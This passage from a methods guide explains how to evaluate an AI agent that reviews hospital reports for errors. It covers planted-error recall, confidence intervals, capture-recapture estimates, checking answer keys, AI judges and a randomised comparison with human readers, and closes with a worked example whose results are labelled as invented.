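The testers run the agent at least three times on every copy, with the same settings, and record the model version and the date. They decide in advance to calculate recall from the first run, since a user would normally run the agent once. The other runs show how much the result varies by chance.

A finding should count as a detection only if it identifies the planted error, because an agent that calls a report flawed for the wrong reason does not help anyone correct it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore scored models both on whether they recognised a solution as flawed and on whether they named the same error as a human expert. One of their datasets contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it.

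Two experts then judge every finding from the untouched copies, and a third settles their disagreements. None of them should know where a finding came from, so someone else first rewrites all the findings in one format and mixes in comments by human reviewers. That person also adds a few invented findings that are certainly wrong. If the experts accept these, they are judging too leniently.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, used such controls after discovering that the first, manual round of scoring in a test of AI code review had recorded claims in four runs whose answers were empty. The rebuilt scoring procedure rejected all 12 invented claims and kept 11 of 12 real ones.

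The results should include recall by error class and severity, precision by class, false alarms per draft, agreement between runs, and cost. Overall precision can hide large differences between classes. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the leading systems' findings about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, while their findings about general issues were false 3% of the time.

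If the agent gives confidence scores, testers should check whether the scores are well calibrated by grouping the findings by score and calculating what share of each group was real.

Costs should include the experts' time as well as the price of the model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), 23,652 short AI reviews cost about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. A reviewer agent that opens files and runs code will cost more per review.

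Finally, some copies should contain several errors, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall drops when a paper has more than one. The best comparison puts the same error alone in one copy and with others in another. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors in each copy and found that the severity of the other three made no measurable difference to whether a reviewer caught a given error. Since every copy had four, they couldn't test whether the presence of other errors matters.

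### How many errors are enough

Suppose the agent catches 45 of 50 planted errors. Its measured recall is 90%, but another 50 errors of the same kind might give a different figure. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true recalls that would fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured recall (0.90), $n$ is the number of errors (50), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval for recall is 79% to 96%, so the agent might miss anywhere from about one error in 25 to about one in five.

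The formula most people learn first, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a 95% interval of 82% to 98% if the agent catches 45 of 50 errors. If it catches all 50, the formula gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the same result is 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small tests and found that with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

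A hospital that wants to stop checking something by hand needs a minimum rather than an estimate. Suppose it requires 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. An agent with a recall of exactly 95% would catch all of $n$ independent errors with probability $0.95^n$, so the hospital needs enough errors to make this unlikely:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

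The hospital therefore needs to test the agent on 59 errors if it allows no misses, 93 if it allows one, and 124 if it allows two.

Good agents often fail the shortest version of this test. An agent with a true recall of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 errors. With 124 errors and two misses allowed, the same agent has an 87% chance of passing. The hospital has to choose the number of errors and allowed misses beforehand, because adding errors after each miss until the agent passes would make it easier for a poor agent to pass.

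All of this assumes that the errors are independent, but repeated runs on the same error are not. Kwon ran each set-up three times on each of eight pieces of code with planted defects, which gave 24 results per set-up. One set-up found the defect 22 times and another 14 times. The difference has a p-value of 0.017 if the 24 results are treated as independent. The p-value rises to 0.0625, and the difference is no longer significant, when each piece of code is treated as a single unit.

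In the raw results, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it in 21 of the 32 combinations of set-up and code, so the second and third runs added little information. Kwon estimates that the test would have needed 12 to 25 pieces of code, rather than more runs, to detect the differences of interest.

Repeat runs still help show how much results vary by chance. Two of Kwon's set-ups started with identical prompts, but the first pass found the defect 15 times out of 24 in one and 20 times out of 24 in the other. Kwon did not verify that the model version and settings were the same, so chance may not explain the whole gap. A tester who had run each set-up only once might have credited the difference to an improvement in the second.

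Results for errors in the same draft are also correlated, because a confusing draft makes all of its errors harder to find. The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two independent ones applies here too. If 50 errors are spread evenly over ten drafts and the results within a draft have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 28 independent errors. The interval for 90% recall then widens from 79–96% to about 74–97%. It's better to plant one error of each class in each of 50 drafts than five of each class in each of ten drafts.

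### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planted errors show which known errors the agent misses. To estimate how many natural errors remain in a draft, the hospital can have two checkers read it independently and compare the errors they find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose a statistician finds 20 real errors in a long report, the agent finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The agent found 10 of the statistician's 20 errors, so its recall is about 50%. If its 15 errors are half of all the errors, the total is 30:

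$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of errors each checker found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together they found 25 different errors, so an estimated five remain undetected. The formula should use only confirmed errors, since false alarms would inflate the total. With counts this small, chance could move the estimate by six or seven errors.

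The estimate is usually too low, because the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the report also has 20 errors from discarded runs, which neither checker can see. The counts are still 20, 15 and 10, and the formula still gives 30. But the true total is 50, so 25 errors remain instead of the estimated five.

Errors that are obvious to everyone cause a milder version of the problem. They increase the overlap $m$, which is in the denominator, so the estimate shrinks. With 12 errors in common instead of 10, the formula gives a total of 25, and only two seem to remain undetected. If each checker specialises, the estimate can instead be far too high, because an agent that checks only arithmetic and a person who reads only for method would have almost no findings in common. The hospital should therefore do the calculation separately for each error class.

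Two AI models make a poor pair for this purpose. Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Together, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. One of the two checkers should therefore be a person, who will at least miss different things.

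### Faulty answer keys

When the agent and the answer key disagree, the key may be wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 tests of *fact verifiers*, models that judge whether a document supports a statement. Their 2025 study, *Verifying the Verifiers: Unveiling Pitfalls and Potentials in Fact Verifiers*, found that 117 items (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. These problems can change which tool looks best. MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, ranked second of nine on the original items but fifth after the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items.

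Their method would also suit a hospital. They ran four models on every item and flagged those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three AI judges then examined the models' reasoning, and an item went to people only if all three judges approved. Two people judged each of the remaining 344 items, about a fifth of the total, at roughly four minutes per item. At first they agreed on only 52.4%. The method can't find a wrong label that all four models accept, so the true share of bad items may be higher than 16%.

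*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in which the researchers found 28 defects in their own checking software. They had at first blamed the model for all but one. Most of the defects made the checker reject correct work. In one case, a program with a timing error had generated the reference answers, so checking the program against them always showed perfect agreement. The researchers noticed the error only when three models gave identical answers that differed from the reference answers.

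The hospital should therefore have a second expert confirm each planted error before the test, and have somebody recheck every error the agent misses before counting it as a miss. To keep the check fair, that person should also recheck a sample of the errors the agent caught.

### AI judges

Matching hundreds of findings to planted errors is tedious, so many researchers have a model do it. This works fairly well with a fixed answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges from different companies, whose verdicts on detections correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. For one paper, a researcher who hadn't seen the judges' verdicts agreed with them on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges credited a detection that the researcher rejected, which raised the detection rate on that paper from 31% to 35%.

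The judges agreed much less about whether a general finding on an untouched paper was a false alarm, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.58. That question has no answer key, so the hospital should leave it to its experts.

A judge might also favour reviews by models from its own company. To test this, Zubeldia and colleagues compared each judge with the other two on the same reviews. Judges credited reviewers from their own company with fewer detections than the other judges did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This result is good evidence against favouritism when the judge has a key. It does not rule out a preference that all the models share, because all three judges would then err in the same direction.

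This preference is a greater danger when a judge rates the quality of a review. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) criticises King and Worthington's comparison on these grounds, because they had GPT-5.5 choose between Claude's reviews and human ones. Li also doubts the former editors' verdicts in that study, because the editors had not read the papers as closely as the authors or reviewers had.

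The study that Newsroom America reported shows how AI reviews can mislead AI judges. Nine models decided whether to accept each paper, based on either AI or human reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the conferences had the human reviews when they made their decisions. Those decisions are also an unreliable standard for judging the models. Kim and colleagues cite two NeurIPS experiments in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

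### Memorised papers and outdated results

If the hospital uses unpublished drafts, the agent cannot have been trained on the originals. A journal that tests an agent on published papers should choose recent ones. Zubeldia and colleagues took all their papers from two days, both after every model they used had finished training. The hospital should also keep its planted errors and answer key private, or a later model may be trained on them.

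A test result applies only to one model version, with one set of instructions, checking one author agent. If any of these changes, the hospital needs to test again, but it doesn't have to repeat everything. It can keep 60 planted errors in reserve, never use them to adjust the reviewer's instructions, and test the reviewer on them after each update. Prices also change. One of the six models in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* was due to double in price on 1 December 2026.

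### A randomised comparison

An agent can pass all these tests and still leave the hospital worse off if people read less carefully because of it. The decisive test compares the errors left in the final document after review by people alone, by the agent alone, and by people with the agent.

Li found no studies in a realistic setting of how AI reviews affect ordinary peer review, in which authors have to answer every comment. There are comparisons for other kinds of checking, such as cleaning clinical trial data. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning* (2025), AI assistance cut data cleaners' error rate from 54.67% to 8.48% and reduced unnecessary queries about 15-fold. The study compared assisted with unassisted work, so it doesn't show whether the AI would have done as well alone.

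The hospital could run its own comparison as follows:

1. Plant the same number of errors of each class in every draft, including errors that the agent cannot detect.
2. Put a copy of each draft through all three conditions. Assign readers at random, so that nobody sees the same draft twice and everyone works both with and without the agent.
3. In the agent-only condition, let the author agent correct its draft in response to the findings.
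4. Have experts who do not know the condition count the errors left in each final version, including any new ones.
5. Record how long each reader took.

The agent-only condition shows whether the readers add anything. They may catch errors that the agent missed, but they may also reject correct findings.

The number of drafts depends on how much the results vary. Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference the hospital cares about, and $\sigma_d$ the standard deviation of the difference between two conditions on the same draft. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital needs about

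$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

drafts. If $\sigma_d$ is two errors and $\delta$ is one error per draft, that makes 32 drafts. Two of the conditions need readers, so at two hours per draft the comparison takes 128 hours of reading. This is expensive for a small team, and several hospitals or journals might share the work.

The comparison should start after people have used the agent for a while, because readers who have just received it don't trust it yet and may check more carefully than they will after three months of clean reports. The hospital can tell readers that some drafts over the coming months will contain planted errors, without saying which, and remove the errors before anyone uses the reports.

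### A filled-in example

Suppose the hospital tests an agent on 60 drafts. It makes five copies of each draft: one unchanged, three with one planted error each, and one with all three errors. Half the planted errors in each class are serious. The hospital runs the agent three times on each of the 300 copies, for a total of 900 runs costing $1,350 at $1.50 each. It also runs the agent on old reports containing 30 natural errors that the hospital later corrected. All the results are invented.

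| Measure | Number contradicts its file | Citation does not support claim | Method does not suit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 100% (94–100%) | 80% (68–88%) | 35% (24–48%) |
| Serious planted errors caught | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Caught with all three errors in one copy | 60 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
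| Same result in all three runs | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Natural errors caught | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Precision on untouched drafts | 54 of 60 (90%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 23 of 92 (25%) |
| False alarms per untouched draft | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Real errors among findings with 90% confidence | 46 of 50 (92%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The agent passes the test for numbers because it caught more than 59 errors and missed none. The interval starts at 94% rather than 95% because it allows for error in both directions. The agent also caught all ten natural errors, though that result would also fit a recall of 72%. For citations, it is useful for a first check but misses about one error in five. Its findings about method are mostly wrong, and its confidence scores do not help separate the correct findings from the wrong ones.

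The hospital then runs the randomised comparison on 32 other drafts, each with three planted errors per class.

| Errors left per draft | Numbers | Citations | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Agent alone | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Readers with the agent | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Readers with the agent leave the fewest errors overall. Compared with readers alone, they leave 1.7 fewer errors in numbers and citations per draft but 0.4 more method errors (95% interval 0.1 to 0.7). Using the agent is therefore worthwhile unless a method error does more than about four times as much damage as an error in a number or citation, which may well be the case when the report recommends closing beds.

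These results support adopting the agent for part of the work. The readers can stop comparing numbers with output files, except in an occasional sample. They should resolve the agent's findings on citations and still open every source that the recommendation depends on. The hospital should turn off the agent's findings about method and have a reader judge the method before seeing its report. It should then repeat the comparison with this new procedure to see whether the extra 0.4 method errors disappear.
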